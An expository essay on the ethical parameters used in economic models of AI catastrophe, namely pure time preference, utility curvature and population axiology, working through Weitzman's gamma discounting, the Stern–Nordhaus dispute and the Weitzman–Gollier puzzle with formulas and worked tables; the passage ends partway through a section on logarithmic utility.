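# Averaging Ethical Disagreement into Single Parameters: Gamma Discounting, Moral Uncertainty and Models of AI Catastrophe

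## Which ethical numbers does a model of AI catastrophe need, and why do people disagree about them?

Economists' formal models of AI catastrophe weigh the expected gains from AI, chiefly faster growth, against the probability of human extinction or a comparable loss. Charles Jones's *The AI Dilemma* presents one such model, and *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) belongs to the same young literature. Many of the inputs are forecasts, such as how fast the economy will grow and how likely a catastrophe is. Two are ethical: the weight given to the welfare of people who live later, and the value placed on those people existing at all. Economists have argued about the weight for about a century, and philosophers about the value for about half as long, without reaching agreement on either.

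Two well-known proposals reduce this disagreement to a single number. The economist Martin Weitzman asked more than 2,000 economists for a discount rate and averaged the weights their answers implied. Philosophers who work on moral uncertainty propose weighting each moral theory by its credence, the probability that someone assigns to its being true.

### Discounting

At 3% interest, a borrower who takes £100 today owes £103 in a year. Economists reverse this calculation to find the present value of a future sum. In the example from *Debating Climate Economics* (2019), £103 next year has a present value of £100. The 3% is a discount rate, r, the yearly percentage by which a future benefit counts for less than the same benefit today. A benefit t years ahead is weighted by the discount factor, which is exp(−rt) if the rate stays constant.

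The choice of discount rate hardly matters over one year but matters a great deal over a hundred. £1 in 100 years is worth 37p today at 1% and about two-thirds of a penny at 5%, a difference of more than fifty times. Over a given period, this ratio depends only on the gap between the rates, so the philosopher Greaves (2017), in *Discounting for Public Policy*, gets the same factor of 54 from rates of 2% and 6%.

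Most arguments about r run through the Ramsey rule, named after the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey, who wrote on optimal saving in 1928:

r = δ + ηg

Pure time preference, δ, is the rate at which welfare, not money, counts for less because it comes later. Growth, g, is the yearly rise in consumption per head. The curvature of utility, η, measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people grow richer. An extra pound does half as much good for someone twice as rich if η = 1, and a quarter as much if η = 2.

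Cropper, Freeman and colleagues (2014), in *Declining Discount Rates*, derive the rule by finding the ε for which a planner would be indifferent between ε pounds now and £1 at time t, because both add the same welfare. If u′(c) is the welfare that one more pound adds at consumption c, then u′(c₀)ε = exp(−δt)u′(cₜ). Under the utility function that economists normally use, u′(c) equals c to the power −η, and consumption growing at rate g is exp(gt) times its initial level by time t. Solving for ε gives exp(−(δ + ηg)t), which is a discount factor at the rate δ + ηg.

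The derivation also shows which rate to use in a given model. A cost-benefit study in pounds doesn't convert money into utility, so its discount rate must account for both the delay and the recipients being richer, which r does. A model that converts consumption into utility already accounts for the recipients' wealth, so it needs only δ, and using r would count the wealth effect twice. If δ = 0.1%, η = 1 and g = 1.3%, people will be about 3.7 times as rich after a century. An extra pound will then bring them 27% of the welfare it brings today, and discounting at δ reduces that to 25%. Discounting the pound directly at r = 1.4% also gives 25%.

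A modeller of extinction has reason to use the utility version, because the Ramsey rule is meant for small changes to a path of consumption that continues, and extinction ends the path. The rule is difficult to apply even to damage well short of extinction. In *Ramsey discounting calls for subtracting climate damages from economic growth rates*, Kelleher and Wagner (2018) point out that g must be growth in consumption after damage is subtracted, and that a National Academies report on the cost of carbon had used growth in output before damage.

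### Which terms are values

Greaves treats g as an empirical quantity, however hard to predict, and δ and η as evaluative. But η can be read in two ways. On one reading it describes people as they are, and researchers can estimate it. Christian Gollier infers values between 2 and 4 from how much insurance people buy, while British income tax implied 1.97 in 1973–4 and 1.3 to 1.4 in the late 1990s, assuming the government wanted every taxpayer to give up the same amount of utility. On the other reading η expresses how much inequality ought to trouble us, between rich and poor or between generations, which insurance records can't show. Arthur Okun's "leaky bucket" is a way to elicit this judgement. Suppose one person has £100,000 and another £20,000. A transfer takes £40,000 from the first, but £30,000 leaks away and only £10,000 reaches the second. Someone who thinks the result is neither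 better nor worse is committed to an η of about 1.2.

Published values of δ can also include more than pure time preference. The British Treasury's 3.5% discount rate comes from δ = 1.5%, η = 1 and g = 2%, and Cropper and colleagues explain that this δ includes the likelihood of an event that would wipe out all returns from a policy. A catastrophe model includes the probability of extinction separately, so an analyst who uses such a δ in it risks counting the same danger twice.

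### Stern and Nordhaus

In 2006 the British government published a review of the economics of climate change by Nicholas Stern, who called for deep and immediate cuts in emissions. William Nordhaus of Yale, whose DICE model combines simple models of the economy and the climate, favoured cuts that start modestly and tighten over time. Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018), in *Discounting disentangled*, put Stern's central discount rate at 1.4% and Nordhaus's long-term rate at 4.5%. At those rates, Stern gives climate damage a century away about 22 times as much weight as Nordhaus does. Kelleher (2017), however, in *Descriptive Versus Prescriptive Discounting in Climate Change Policy Analysis*, takes Nordhaus's rate to be roughly 6%, which raises the ratio to about 100.

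Stern accepted the ethical case for weighing all generations' welfare equally, so his δ of 0.1% covers only the yearly chance that humanity dies out from causes other than climate change. With η = 1 and g = 1.3%, this gives his discount rate of 1.4%.

Nordhaus (2006), in *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change*, tested how much of the disagreement δ and η explain. (He calls δ the "social discount rate", a name most economists give to r.) With δ starting at 3% and declining slowly, and η = 1, DICE gave an optimal carbon price of $17.12 per ton for 2005. Cutting δ to 0.1% and changing nothing else raised the price to $159. That is about half of the $311 in Stern's review, so the two models must also differ in other ways. When he kept δ at 0.1% but raised η to 2.25, the price fell to $19.55.

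The near-zero δ had raised the carbon price ninefold, and setting the other ethical parameter to 2.25 reversed nearly all of that increase. In his 2006 abstract, Nordhaus attributed Stern's conclusions to the near-zero rate alone. In the abstract of the published version, *A Review of the Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change* (2007), he attributed them to that rate "combined with a specific utility function", which fits the last run better. Nordhaus chose 2.25 because, together with δ = 0.1%, it reproduces the saving and returns on capital that economists observe. So the run shows that δ makes little difference to the carbon price if r must match the market. The two sides dispute whether r must match the market.

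Stern takes the normative approach. He argues for δ and η on ethical grounds, forecasts g, and accepts the resulting r. Nordhaus takes the market-based approach, which sets r from the returns investors actually earn and then chooses δ and η to fit. Kelleher knows of no philosopher who prefers the market-based approach, but economists are divided.

A serious argument for the market-based approach is that investing in the market may help the future more than a climate project would. Suppose a project costs $100 today and brings $1,000 of benefits in a century. At a 6% return, less than $3 invested today would grow to the same $1,000. The philosopher John Broome replied that the private return omits the harm that private investment does to others, including through the greenhouse gases it causes. To subtract that harm, one must already know how to weigh damage at different dates, which the market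 rate was supposed to provide. Kelleher considers this objection decisive against using private returns as the discount rate, and it is hard to answer.

Nordhaus and Weitzman also objected that Stern had put his own ethics above the preferences that people reveal when they save. Among the answers Greaves collects is that impatience within one's own life is poor evidence about how much the unborn should count. Another is that the objection depends on the economist Stephen Marglin's view that a government acts only for its present voters. Arthur Pigou held that it is also a trustee for later generations, so choosing the market rate on democratic grounds means siding with Marglin against him.

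### Why δ stays open

The case for δ = 0 rests mostly on impartiality. Curing a headache does as much good in one year as in another, if the sufferer and the circumstances are the same. In a second argument, Sarah could live in this century or the next, and she would be slightly better off in the next, with everyone else unaffected. The later life is better for her and worse for nobody, yet it can rank lower if δ is positive.

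Kenneth Arrow gave the best-known reply, that morality permits people to favour those close to them and full impartiality would ask too much. He calculated that, under plausible-looking assumptions, δ = 0 would oblige the present generation to save more than two-thirds of its income for descendants who will be richer anyway. Other economists reduce the required saving by raising η while keeping δ at zero. Arrow's result therefore counts against certain pairs of δ and η, not against δ = 0 by itself. A more technical worry is that undiscounted welfare over an infinite future may have no definite sum. Partha Dasgupta answers that any δ above zero, however tiny, solves this problem, so the worry cannot support a δ of 1% or 3%.

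Drupp and colleagues surveyed over 200 academics who had published on discounting. The most common answer for δ was zero, the median was 0.5% and the mean was 1.1%. People who disagree about δ can still agree on r. *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons* (Nesje, Drupp and Freeman, 2023) reports that an r of 2% has strong support among philosophers and the support of most economists, despite their underlying ethical differences. Modellers of AI already use such surveys. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) adds an AI sector to DICE and reruns the model with several rates, including the mean that philosophers suggested.

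### If nobody comes after

A catastrophe model also requires choosing a population axiology, a theory of which outcomes are better when the number or identity of people differs. Most work on discounting avoids this choice. The standard calculation multiplies each year's discounted utility per person by the number of people alive, then sums over the years. Greaves notes that it treats the number of people as given. Extinction sets that number to zero, so a modeller who still uses the same sum has adopted a population axiology.

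On the total view, an outcome is as good as the sum of welfare over everyone who ever lives, so extinction eliminates all the welfare that later people would have had. The sum is meaningful only if the modeller sets a zero point, the level at which a life becomes worth living. The usual utility function does not supply one. With η = 2, that function is −1/c, which is negative however rich people are, so extinction would count as an improvement. The modeller has to add a constant to set the zero point, and its value is also an ethical choice.

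The average view ranks outcomes by welfare per person, so extinction is a loss if later people would have raised the average and a gain if they would have lowered it. Critical-level views count only the welfare by which each life exceeds a fixed threshold, so the loss from extinction is the total welfare above that threshold in the later lives. Person-affecting views hold that an outcome is better or worse only for people who exist anyway, so adding happy people is no gain, and the loss from extinction is the harm to those alive when it happens.

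An invented example shows how far apart the ethical views are. Ten billion people are alive, and each would have a lifetime welfare of 50 without extinction or 40 with it. Without extinction, 90 billion more people would follow. The table ignores earlier generations and discounting, and sets the critical level at 20.

| View | Effect of extinction if later people would have had 60 each | If they would have had 30 each |
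|---|---|---|
| Total | loss of 5,500 billion units | loss of 2,800 billion units |
| Average | average falls from 59 to 40 | average rises from 32 to 40 |
| Critical-level | loss of 3,700 billion units | loss of 1,000 billion units |
| Person-affecting | loss of 100 billion units | loss of 100 billion units |

In the first column, extinction is 55 times as bad on the total view as on the person-affecting view. A difference of four percentage points in the discount rate produces about the same factor over a century. The choices also interact. Welfare 200 years from now has 82% of the weight of welfare today at δ = 0.1%, but only about 1/400 at δ = 3%, so at the higher rate even someone who holds the total view would find little to lose in the far future.

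As Greaves explains in *Population axiology*, each of these views has a consequence that many people find intolerable. The total view implies that for any world, however good, there is a better one in which a vast population has lives barely worth living (the Repugnant Conclusion). The average view can rank adding a few miserable people above adding many moderately happy ones. Critical-level views have a version of the first problem if the threshold is low and of the second if it is high. Suppose, as a simple person-affecting view holds, that adding a person leaves the world exactly as good as before. Then adding her at welfare 5 and adding her at welfare 100 are both as good as not adding her, and so as good as each other, which is absurd. More elaborate versions avoid this problem but have others. In *Extinction risk and population ethics*, Greaves (2016) compares a "dismissive" view of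 extinction risk with a "serious" one and concludes that the serious view is correct.

Better theorising may not end the dispute. Several philosophers have proved impossibility theorems showing that no axiology can satisfy every condition on certain short lists, though each condition looks compelling alone. In Greaves's account, choosing an axiology then means choosing which intuition one is least unwilling to give up, and people can choose differently without anyone having made a mistake. Better data would narrow the range for g but would not help with that choice. This leaves open what number an analyst may use for δ, or for the value of future lives, when careful people hold different values.

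## How does averaging experts' discount rates produce a rate that falls over time?

Weitzman combined experts' different discount rates by averaging the discount factors they imply. The single rate that reproduces the averaged factor is close to the mean of the rates over short horizons and close to the lowest of them over very long ones. It falls as the horizon lengthens even if every expert believes in a constant rate.

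Weitzman worked with r, the discount rate on consumption. The algebra is the same for δ, the rate of pure time preference, so averaging views about δ also produces a rate that falls over time.

### Averaging weights instead of rates

Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, began from uncertainty about the economy. The discount rate for a date a century away depends on what capital will earn then, which nobody knows. Returns would be very different if a technology unimaginable today brought very fast growth than if people faced crowding, pollution and disappointingly slow progress. He gave each possible future i a probability pᵢ and a rate rᵢ.

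Suppose an investment made now pays £1 at time t, whichever future arrives. In future i, that pound is worth exp(−rᵢt) today if the rate is constant. Its expected worth today is therefore

A(t) = Σ pᵢ exp(−rᵢt)

This is the average discount factor. The case for averaging factors is that a factor multiplies the benefit directly, so the result equals the average of the project's present values across the futures. A rate is part of an exponent, so averaging the rates first gives a smaller present value.

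Newell and Pizer (2003) consider a project that pays $1,000 in 200 years, when the rate is equally likely to be 1% or 7%. At the average rate of 4%, the payment is worth 34 cents today. But it is worth $135 if the rate is 1% and less than a tenth of a cent if the rate is 7%. The average of those two values is about $68, roughly 200 times the value at the average rate.

The gap comes from the shape of exp(−rt). At a fixed horizon of 100 years, the weight drops steeply as r rises from zero, then flattens out because it can never go below zero. At 4%, a pound in 100 years is worth 1.8p. Lowering the rate by three points, to 1%, raises that to 37p, while raising it by three points, to 7%, reduces it by less than 2p. The average of the weights at 1% and 7% is therefore 18p, far above the 1.8p at their average rate of 4%.

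A curve of this shape is convex. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function over a spread of values exceeds the function's value at their average. The gap between the two widens as the horizon lengthens, because the curve bends more sharply, and it widens further when the rates are more spread out. Freeman and Groom (2014) use Jensen's inequality to explain the falling rate in *Positively gamma discounting*.

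### Two experts

Now suppose two experts, whose views count equally, recommend 1% and 7%. The certainty-equivalent rate R(t) is the single rate that gives the averaged weight A(t), so exp(−R(t)t) = A(t), or R(t) = −ln A(t)/t.

| Years ahead | Value of £1 at 1% | Value of £1 at 7% | Average value | Certainty-equivalent rate | Share of the total due to the 1% expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0p | 93.2p | 96.1p | 4.0% | 51.5% |
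| 30 | 74.1p | 12.2p | 43.2p | 2.8% | 85.8% |
| 100 | 36.8p | 0.09p | 18.4p | 1.7% | 99.8% |
| 400 | 1.8p | practically nothing | 0.9p | 1.2% | practically 100% |

After a century, the 7% expert contributes almost nothing to the total, so the average is about half the other expert's value. That halving adds ln 2 divided by t to the yearly rate, where t is the number of years. At 400 years it adds 0.17 percentage points to the other expert's 1%, which is why the table still shows 1.2%.

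Two experts with discount rates of 3% and 5% have the same 4% mean as the pair at 1% and 7%, but their certainty-equivalent rate barely falls for a generation. Freeman and Groom give 4.0%, 3.9%, 3.6% and 3.2% for the same four horizons. At 100 years, averaging this pair's discount factors gives a future pound about one and a half times the weight it has at a flat 4%. Averaging the factors for the 1% and 7% pair gives it ten times the weight.

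### Why the rate must fall

The proof for any number of rates is easiest with a second quantity, the forward rate r(t). This is the speed at which the averaged weight is shrinking at time t, as a proportion of the weight that remains: r(t) = −A′(t)/A(t). Differentiating A(t) gives

r(t) = Σ wᵢ(t) rᵢ, where wᵢ(t) = pᵢ exp(−rᵢt)/A(t)

So the forward rate is a weighted mean of the original rates, and each rate's weight is its share of the average discount factor. The last column of the table shows this share for the 1% expert.

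At t = 0 all the exponentials equal 1, so each share equals the original probability and r(0) is the ordinary mean of the rates. As t grows, the ratio of any higher rate's share to the lowest rate's share shrinks to zero, because it is proportional to exp(−(rᵢ − r_min)t). The lowest rate's share therefore approaches 1, and r(t) approaches r_min.

Between those two ends the forward rate never rises. Differentiating the shares gives wᵢ′(t) = wᵢ(t)(r(t) − rᵢ), so any rate above the current average loses share and any rate below it gains. Putting this into the formula for r(t) gives

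r′(t) = −Σ wᵢ(t)(rᵢ − r(t))²

The right-hand side is minus the variance of the experts' rates, weighted by their current shares. The forward rate therefore falls at a speed equal to that variance, and it stays constant only if everyone agrees. *Risk-Adjusted Gamma Discounting* (Weitzman 2009) gives the intuition that high rates drop out of the average over time because they discount their own weight fastest.

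The certainty-equivalent rate R(t) is the average of the forward rate from today to time t. Both rates start at the same value and fall toward the same limit, but R(t) approaches it more slowly. For the experts at 1% and 7%, R(t) is 2.8% at 30 years, when the forward rate is already below 1.9%.

The proof also requires rates to persist, so that a rate that starts low stays low. Cropper and colleagues note that the certainty-equivalent rate is constant if each year's rate is an independent draw. If a coin toss chose between 1% and 7% every year, the certainty-equivalent rate would be 3.96% over both one year and four hundred, because long runs of low rates would be too rare to matter. Weitzman argued that even if interest rates return to some long-run mean, nobody knows what that mean is, so part of the uncertainty is permanent. Two centuries of American interest rates give him some support,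 since Newell and Pizer found that a random walk, in which shocks never fade, fitted them better than a model in which rates return to a known mean. Experts' rates persist automatically, because each expert names a single rate for all dates.

### The survey of 2,160 economists

In *Gamma Discounting* (2001), Weitzman drew the spread of rates from people's opinions instead of possible futures. He emailed economists with doctorates and asked them to take "all relevant considerations into account" and say which real interest rate (one with inflation removed) they thought "should be used to discount over time" the expected gains and costs of projects "being proposed to mitigate the possible effects of global climate change".

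The text accompanying Weitzman's question asked for a "gut feeling" or an answer "off the top of your head", according to Freeman and Groom. Many economists were reluctant to name one rate, probably because they knew that the right rate depends on the model, and Weitzman had to press them. They could also answer with either a forecast of a market return or an ethical view.

He received 2,160 replies from 48 countries, with rates ranging from −3% to 27%. The textbook chapter *The Rate of Discount for Public Investments* reports that the great majority lay between 1% and 6% and the most common answer was 2%. The mean was 3.96% and the standard deviation 2.94% (restated in Deng, Yu and Zhang, 2023, *On time-consistent equilibrium stopping under aggregation of diverse discount rates*).

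### The gamma formula

Weitzman could have averaged the 2,160 discount factors directly. He noticed, however, that the answers closely followed a gamma distribution, a family of probability curves over positive numbers that can have a peak at low values and a long tail of high ones. Its density, which gives the relative frequency of each rate x, is

f(x) = [β^α/Γ(α)] · x^(α−1) · exp(−βx)

Here α sets the shape of the curve, β sets how quickly the tail thins out, and Γ(α) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The average discount factor is now an integral instead of a sum:

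A(t) = ∫ exp(−xt) f(x) dx = [β^α/Γ(α)] ∫ x^(α−1) exp(−(β+t)x) dx

The last integral has the gamma form again, with β + t in place of β, so it equals Γ(α)/(β+t)^α. The Γ(α) terms cancel and leave

A(t) = [β/(β+t)]^α

The forward rate is −A′(t)/A(t), so

r(t) = α/(β+t)

A gamma distribution has mean μ = α/β and variance σ² = α/β². Hence α = μ²/σ² and β = μ/σ², and substituting these gives

r(t) = μ/(1 + tσ²/μ)

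An analyst needs only the mean (μ) and standard deviation (σ) of the experts' answers to calculate the whole schedule of discount rates. If the experts all agree, σ is zero and the rate stays at μ forever. Otherwise, the forward rate falls to half its starting value after μ/σ² years. With the survey's figures, μ = 0.0396 and σ = 0.0294, that takes about 46 years.

Weitzman rounded the result into steps, which *The Rate of Discount for Public Investments* reproduces: 4% for years 1 to 5, 3% for years 6 to 25, 2% for years 26 to 75, 1% for years 76 to 300, and 0% after that.

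These are forward rates, which an analyst has to apply one after another. Freeman and Groom instead report the certainty-equivalent rate for the whole horizon, which for a gamma distribution is R(t) = (α/t) ln(1 + t/β). They also fit the distribution differently, using only the positive answers and choosing the α and β that make those answers most probable. This gives α = 2.54 and β = 63.08, whereas matching the survey's mean and standard deviation gives α = 1.81 and β = 45.8. The table shows how much the results differ.

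| Years ahead | Forward rate, from mean and standard deviation | Certainty-equivalent rate, from mean and standard deviation | Forward rate, Freeman and Groom's fit | Certainty-equivalent rate, Freeman and Groom's fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.88% | 3.92% | 3.96% | 4.00% |
| 30 | 2.39% | 3.05% | 2.73% | 3.29% |
| 100 | 1.24% | 2.10% | 1.56% | 2.41% |
| 400 | 0.41% | 1.03% | 0.55% | 1.27% |

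"The gamma rate at 100 years" can therefore mean anything from 1.2% to 2.4%, and most of the difference comes from the choice between the two kinds of rate. Confusing them can cause large errors. If you apply each of Weitzman's steps in order, £1,000 due in 200 years is worth £47 today. Someone who looks up the rate for year 200, which is 1%, and applies it to the whole period gets £135. A flat rate of 3.96% gives 36p.

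The formula addresses a problem Weitzman raised in 1998. Constant discounting makes a cataclysm in 400 years far less important than one in 300 years, although hardly anyone feels that way about dates so distant. At a constant 3.96%, the later cataclysm has 1.9% of the weight of the earlier one. Under the gamma formula, with the survey's mean and standard deviation, it has 63% of the weight.

The far end of the schedule, though, depends on very few answers and on the gamma curve Weitzman fitted to the responses. Brody and Hughston (2018), in *Social Discounting and the Long Rate of Interest*, prove again that the averaged rate of a finite group settles at the lowest rate any member holds. A gamma curve, however, gives some probability to rates arbitrarily close to zero, so its forward rate keeps falling towards zero. The 0% in Weitzman's last step comes from this property of the curve and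 from rounding down.

Averaging the raw answers would not have led to 0% either. Three of them were negative, and a rate of −3% makes a future pound count for more than a present one. A single reply of −3% among 2,160 would push the average weight of a pound above 1 within about 256 years. By year 400, that one reply would make a future pound worth at least £75 today. Weitzman's 1998 theorem assumes that no rate is negative, and the gamma curve covers only positive rates. Both restrictions are sensible, but imposing either one means deciding whose opinions count before averaging them.

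### How much the patient minority matters

The effect on a policy depends on how late its costs and benefits arrive. Freeman and Groom valued several British and American examples at a flat 4% and again with gamma discounting. Gamma discounting raised the cost of decommissioning Britain's closed nuclear power stations by only 15%, from £39.1 billion to £45.0 billion. It raised the benefits of the first phase of the High Speed 2 railway by half, and the social cost of carbon, which is the damage done by emitting one more ton, from $5.71 to $15.93.

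Dong, Tol and Wang (2025), in *The Weitzman premium on the social cost of carbon*, applied the idea to the general public. They used survey answers from 79,273 people in 76 countries to assign each person a δ and an η, then calculated the social cost of carbon that each pair implies. Each figure is a sum of future damages weighted by one person's discount factors, so averaging the figures amounts to averaging the factors. The mean was $30.5 per ton of carbon. When they instead averaged everyone's δ and η and ran the calculation once, they got $5.4.

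That mean is higher than the figure implied by about three-quarters of the respondents' views. The median was only $7. A respondent with δ near zero can pull the average up without any fixed limit, but one with a high δ can't pull it below zero. Across countries, Dong and colleagues found that the spread of δ had no systematic effect on the result, but that a higher proportion of people whose δ or η was zero raised it.

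The exact multiple deserves less trust than the direction. The public survey measured patience and willingness to take risks on general scales, not δ and η themselves, and the researchers rescaled the answers to match the range experts had given Drupp and colleagues. They also set a floor of zero for both parameters, which matters a good deal because the people at zero drive the result. Under other assumptions, the mean was between 2.7 and 195 times the figure for average preferences. The 195 comes from a damage function in which warming brings benefits at first and harm later, so the figure for average preferences reflects mostly the benefits.

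### Governments that use falling rates

By 2014, Britain, France, Norway and Denmark had adopted discount rates that fall over time, and the Netherlands and Sweden were considering them. The United States still used constant rates of 3% and 7%. In Britain's 2003 schedule, the certainty-equivalent rate falls from 3.5% to 2% over 300 years. France's 2005 schedule sets the forward rate at 4% for the first 30 years and 2% afterwards, which brings the certainty-equivalent rate down to 2.2% after 300 years.

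Gollier writes in *Gamma discounters are short-termist* that Britain, France and Norway use Weitzman's rule to evaluate long-term policies. This is true of the general idea, but neither the British nor the French schedule of discount rates averages experts' opinions. Cropper and colleagues trace the decline in the British rate to Newell and Pizer's model of American government bond rates. The French schedule roughly matches a calculation in which consumption grows at 0.5% a year with probability one-third and at 2% with probability two-thirds. Both schedules are based on uncertainty about the economy, so their adoption is weak evidence that governments accept averaging as a way to handle ethical disagreement.

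### What Weitzman claimed and what he proved

Weitzman presented gamma discounting as a new approach to "resolving the perennial dilemma of being uncertain about what discount rate to use". Its appeal is that economists can evaluate a project without first settling who is right, because the spread of their answers becomes one of the inputs. In 1998 he also concluded that policy on long-term problems should lean towards whatever would be best if the low rate were correct.

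The theorem is sound within the limits Weitzman stated. The investment must be small compared with the world economy, and its uncertainty must be unrelated to how well the economy does. But applying the theorem to a survey requires another assumption, because pᵢ is the probability that a particular future occurs in the 1998 model and the proportion of economists who gave a particular answer in the survey. *The Rate of Discount for Public Investments* treats each answer as a draw from the distribution of rates that might be correct, so a rate named by 10% of respondents has a 10% chance of being the right one. That is a strong assumption even if a right answer exists. Weitzman later wrote that his earlier work had taken the gamma probabilities as given.

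Weitzman had also not proved that analysts should average discount factors, only what follows if they do. Gollier and Weitzman (2009) acknowledge in *How Should the Distant Future Be Discounted when Discount Rates are Uncertain?* that his papers had left the argument for doing so at "the intuitive or heuristic level". The choice determines whether the discount rate falls or rises over time, because averaging the project's value at the final date instead, with the same rates and probabilities, produces a rising rate.

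## Should one average present values or future values?

Weitzman compared a project's cost and benefit in today's money. An analyst can just as well compare them in the money of the year when the benefit arrives. The two comparisons always agree when the interest rate is known, but they can give opposite answers when it is uncertain. Using future money produces a discount rate that rises towards the highest possible value, and the justification for it looks as good as Weitzman's. Economists call this conflict the Weitzman–Gollier puzzle. Pazner and Razin noticed the divergence in 1975, and Gollier turned it into an objection to Weitzman's method in 2004.

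### One project, two loans

Suppose a project costs £1 today and pays £X for certain in t years. The interest rate will be rᵢ with probability pᵢ. People will learn the rate just after they decide on the project, and it will never change again.

A planner can borrow against the payoff. In future i, a lender advances X exp(−rᵢt) today and the planner later repays the loan with the £X, so the whole net gain or loss falls today. The average net gain is the expected net present value, X·A(t) − 1, where A(t) is Weitzman's average discount factor. A planner who requires this average to be positive is using Weitzman's falling rate.

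The planner can also borrow the £1 cost. By time t the debt has grown to exp(rᵢt), so the whole gain or loss falls at the end. Its average is X − F(t), where

F(t) = Σ pᵢ exp(rᵢt)

This is the expected net future value. To make it positive, the project must grow faster than ln F(t)/t a year. The proof that this rate rises mirrors the proof that Weitzman's falls. F(t) grows at the proportional speed

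F′(t)/F(t) = Σ vᵢ(t) rᵢ, where vᵢ(t) = pᵢ exp(rᵢt)/F(t)

The speed is a weighted mean of the possible rates, and the weights shift towards the higher rates because those compound faster. Its derivative is the variance of the rates under the weights vᵢ(t), this time with a plus sign. The required rate ln F(t)/t is the average of this speed from today to time t, so it starts at the ordinary mean of the rates and climbs towards the highest.

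For two equally likely rates of 1% and 7%, the results are:

| Years ahead | Discount rate, averaging present values | Discount rate, averaging future values | Payoff needed per £1, present values | Payoff needed per £1, future values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0% | 4.0% | £1.04 | £1.04 |
| 30 | 2.8% | 5.2% | £2.32 | £4.76 |
| 100 | 1.7% | 6.3% | £5.42 | £550 |
| 400 | 1.2% | 6.8% | £109 | £723 billion |

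Any project between the two thresholds passes one test and fails the other. *Yes, We Should Discount the Far-Distant Future at Its Lowest Possible Rate* (Freeman, 2009) constructs one by setting its growth rate halfway between the two discount rates. Over 100 years that rate is 4%, so a project costing £1 million would pay £54.6 million. The next table shows its net value in the money of three different years.

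| Valued in the money of | If the rate is 1% | If the rate is 7% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | gain of £19.1m | loss of £0.95m | gain of £9.1m |
| Year 50 | gain of £31.5m | loss of £31.5m | zero |
| Year 100 | gain of £51.9m | loss of £1,042m | loss of £495m |

In every row, the project is a good idea if the rate is 1% and a bad idea if it is 7%. Only the relative size of the gain and the loss changes. Moving the valuation from today to year 100 multiplies the gain at 1% by 2.7 and the loss at 7% by 1,097, so the possible loss comes to dominate the average.

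Cameron Hepburn and Ben Groom showed in 2007 that analysts could also choose other valuation dates, each with its own schedule of discount rates. Gollier (2009), in *Expected net present value, expected net future value, and the Ramsey rule*, found this unsatisfactory because their model doesn't determine which date to use. He had been harsher in 2004, when he wrote that "Weitzman and I cannot be both right" and added that he thought both were wrong because both criteria were arbitrary.

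### Two questions that sound alike

Buchholz (2014) argues in the working paper *Discounting in an Uncertain World* that the two rules answer different questions. Averaging present values gives the amount people must invest on average to have £1 for certain at the end. If the interest rate is equally likely to be 1% or 7% for a century, that amount is 18p. Averaging future values gives the amount they must invest for certain to have £1 on average, which is less than a fifth of a penny. That sum grows to about £2 if the rate is 7% and to half a penny if it is 1%.

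Weitzman's question suits people who will learn the rate before they have to invest. Buchholz's example is a government that must choose today between clean technologies whose costs it will learn later. Once it knows the costs, it has to build enough capacity to keep greenhouse gases below a fixed limit. He considers Gollier's question closer to ordinary decision theory, where the cost is known and the payoff is not. In his view neither rule is wrong, and which one applies depends on the circumstances of the decision.

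This explains why the numbers differ but does not settle what to do about the £54.6 million project. Its cost and payoff are certain, and the only unknown is what the money could have earned elsewhere. To weigh the gain in one future against the loss in the other, a planner has to know how much good an extra pound would do in each. People a century from now will probably be much richer if capital has earned 7% a year than if it has earned 1%, so an extra pound would do them less good.

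In *Discounting the Long-Distant Future* (2008), Buchholz and Schumacher looked for the certain growth rate that would leave someone as well off, in expected utility, as investing at the uncertain rate and living on the proceeds at time t. The answer depends on η, the degree of risk aversion. Suppose the rate over a century is equally likely to be 1% or 7%. If η = 0, so that every pound counts equally however rich people are, the certain rate is 6.3%, as when averaging future values. If η = 1, it is 4%, the plain mean. If η = 2, it is 1.7%, the same as Weitzman's rate, because utility is then −1/c and averaging the utility of exp(rᵢt) amounts to averaging exp(−rᵢt). Buchholz and Schumacher thought Weitzman's present-value argument questionable but his falling rate reasonable, since a plausible degree of risk aversion also produces it.

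### The resolution

Gollier and Weitzman resolved the puzzle together in a peer-reviewed 2010 article in *Economics Letters*. They model a single agent who represents the whole economy. Just before time zero, she must decide whether to invest in a small, safe project. At time zero, she learns the permanent return on capital and then chooses the best consumption plan for that return.

Let mᵢ(0) be the welfare she gets from one more pound today in future i, and mᵢ(t) the welfare she gets from one more pound at time t, with any pure time preference already included. By saving a pound today she can have exp(rᵢt) pounds at time t. If that exchange raised her welfare she would save more, and if it lowered her welfare she would save less. On the best plan it does neither, so

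mᵢ(0) = mᵢ(t) exp(rᵢt)

A project that costs £1 and pays £X raises her expected welfare if

X Σ pᵢmᵢ(t) > Σ pᵢmᵢ(0)

She can rewrite this condition in today's money by replacing mᵢ(t) with mᵢ(0) exp(−rᵢt):

X Σ qᵢ exp(−rᵢt) > 1, where qᵢ = pᵢmᵢ(0)/Σ pⱼmⱼ(0)

Or she can rewrite it in the money of time t by replacing mᵢ(0) with mᵢ(t) exp(rᵢt):

X > Σ kᵢ(t) exp(rᵢt), where kᵢ(t) = pᵢmᵢ(t)/Σ pⱼmⱼ(t)

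The version in today's money has Weitzman's form and the other has Gollier's, with adjusted weights in place of the probabilities. They are the same inequality, so the same projects pass both, and both imply the same discount rate, which falls towards the lowest possible return. The earlier proof applies unchanged to the weights qᵢ because they do not depend on t. As the horizon lengthens, the weights kᵢ(t) shift towards the low-return futures, where people are poorer, and this shift outweighs the faster compounding in the high-return futures.

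Buchholz calls the adjusted probabilities "rather ad hoc". This seems too harsh, because the weights follow directly from the condition that the project raise expected welfare. His complaint is stronger against the original puzzle, which assumed that a pound counted the same in every future, an assumption that Gollier and Weitzman replaced.

### Why logarithmic utility gives Weitzman's formula

Weitzman's own formula uses the plain probabilities pᵢ, so it is exact only if qᵢ = pᵢ. This requires a pound today to be worth the same to the agent whichever return she learns about, as it is when η = 1 and utility is the logarithm of consumption.

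A higher return gives her a reason to spend less today, because each pound saved will buy more later, but also a reason to spend more, because she needs to save less for any given future consumption. With logarithmic utility the two effects cancel. She consumes the fraction 1 − exp(−δ) of her wealth at time zero whatever the return, so mᵢ(0) is the same in every future.

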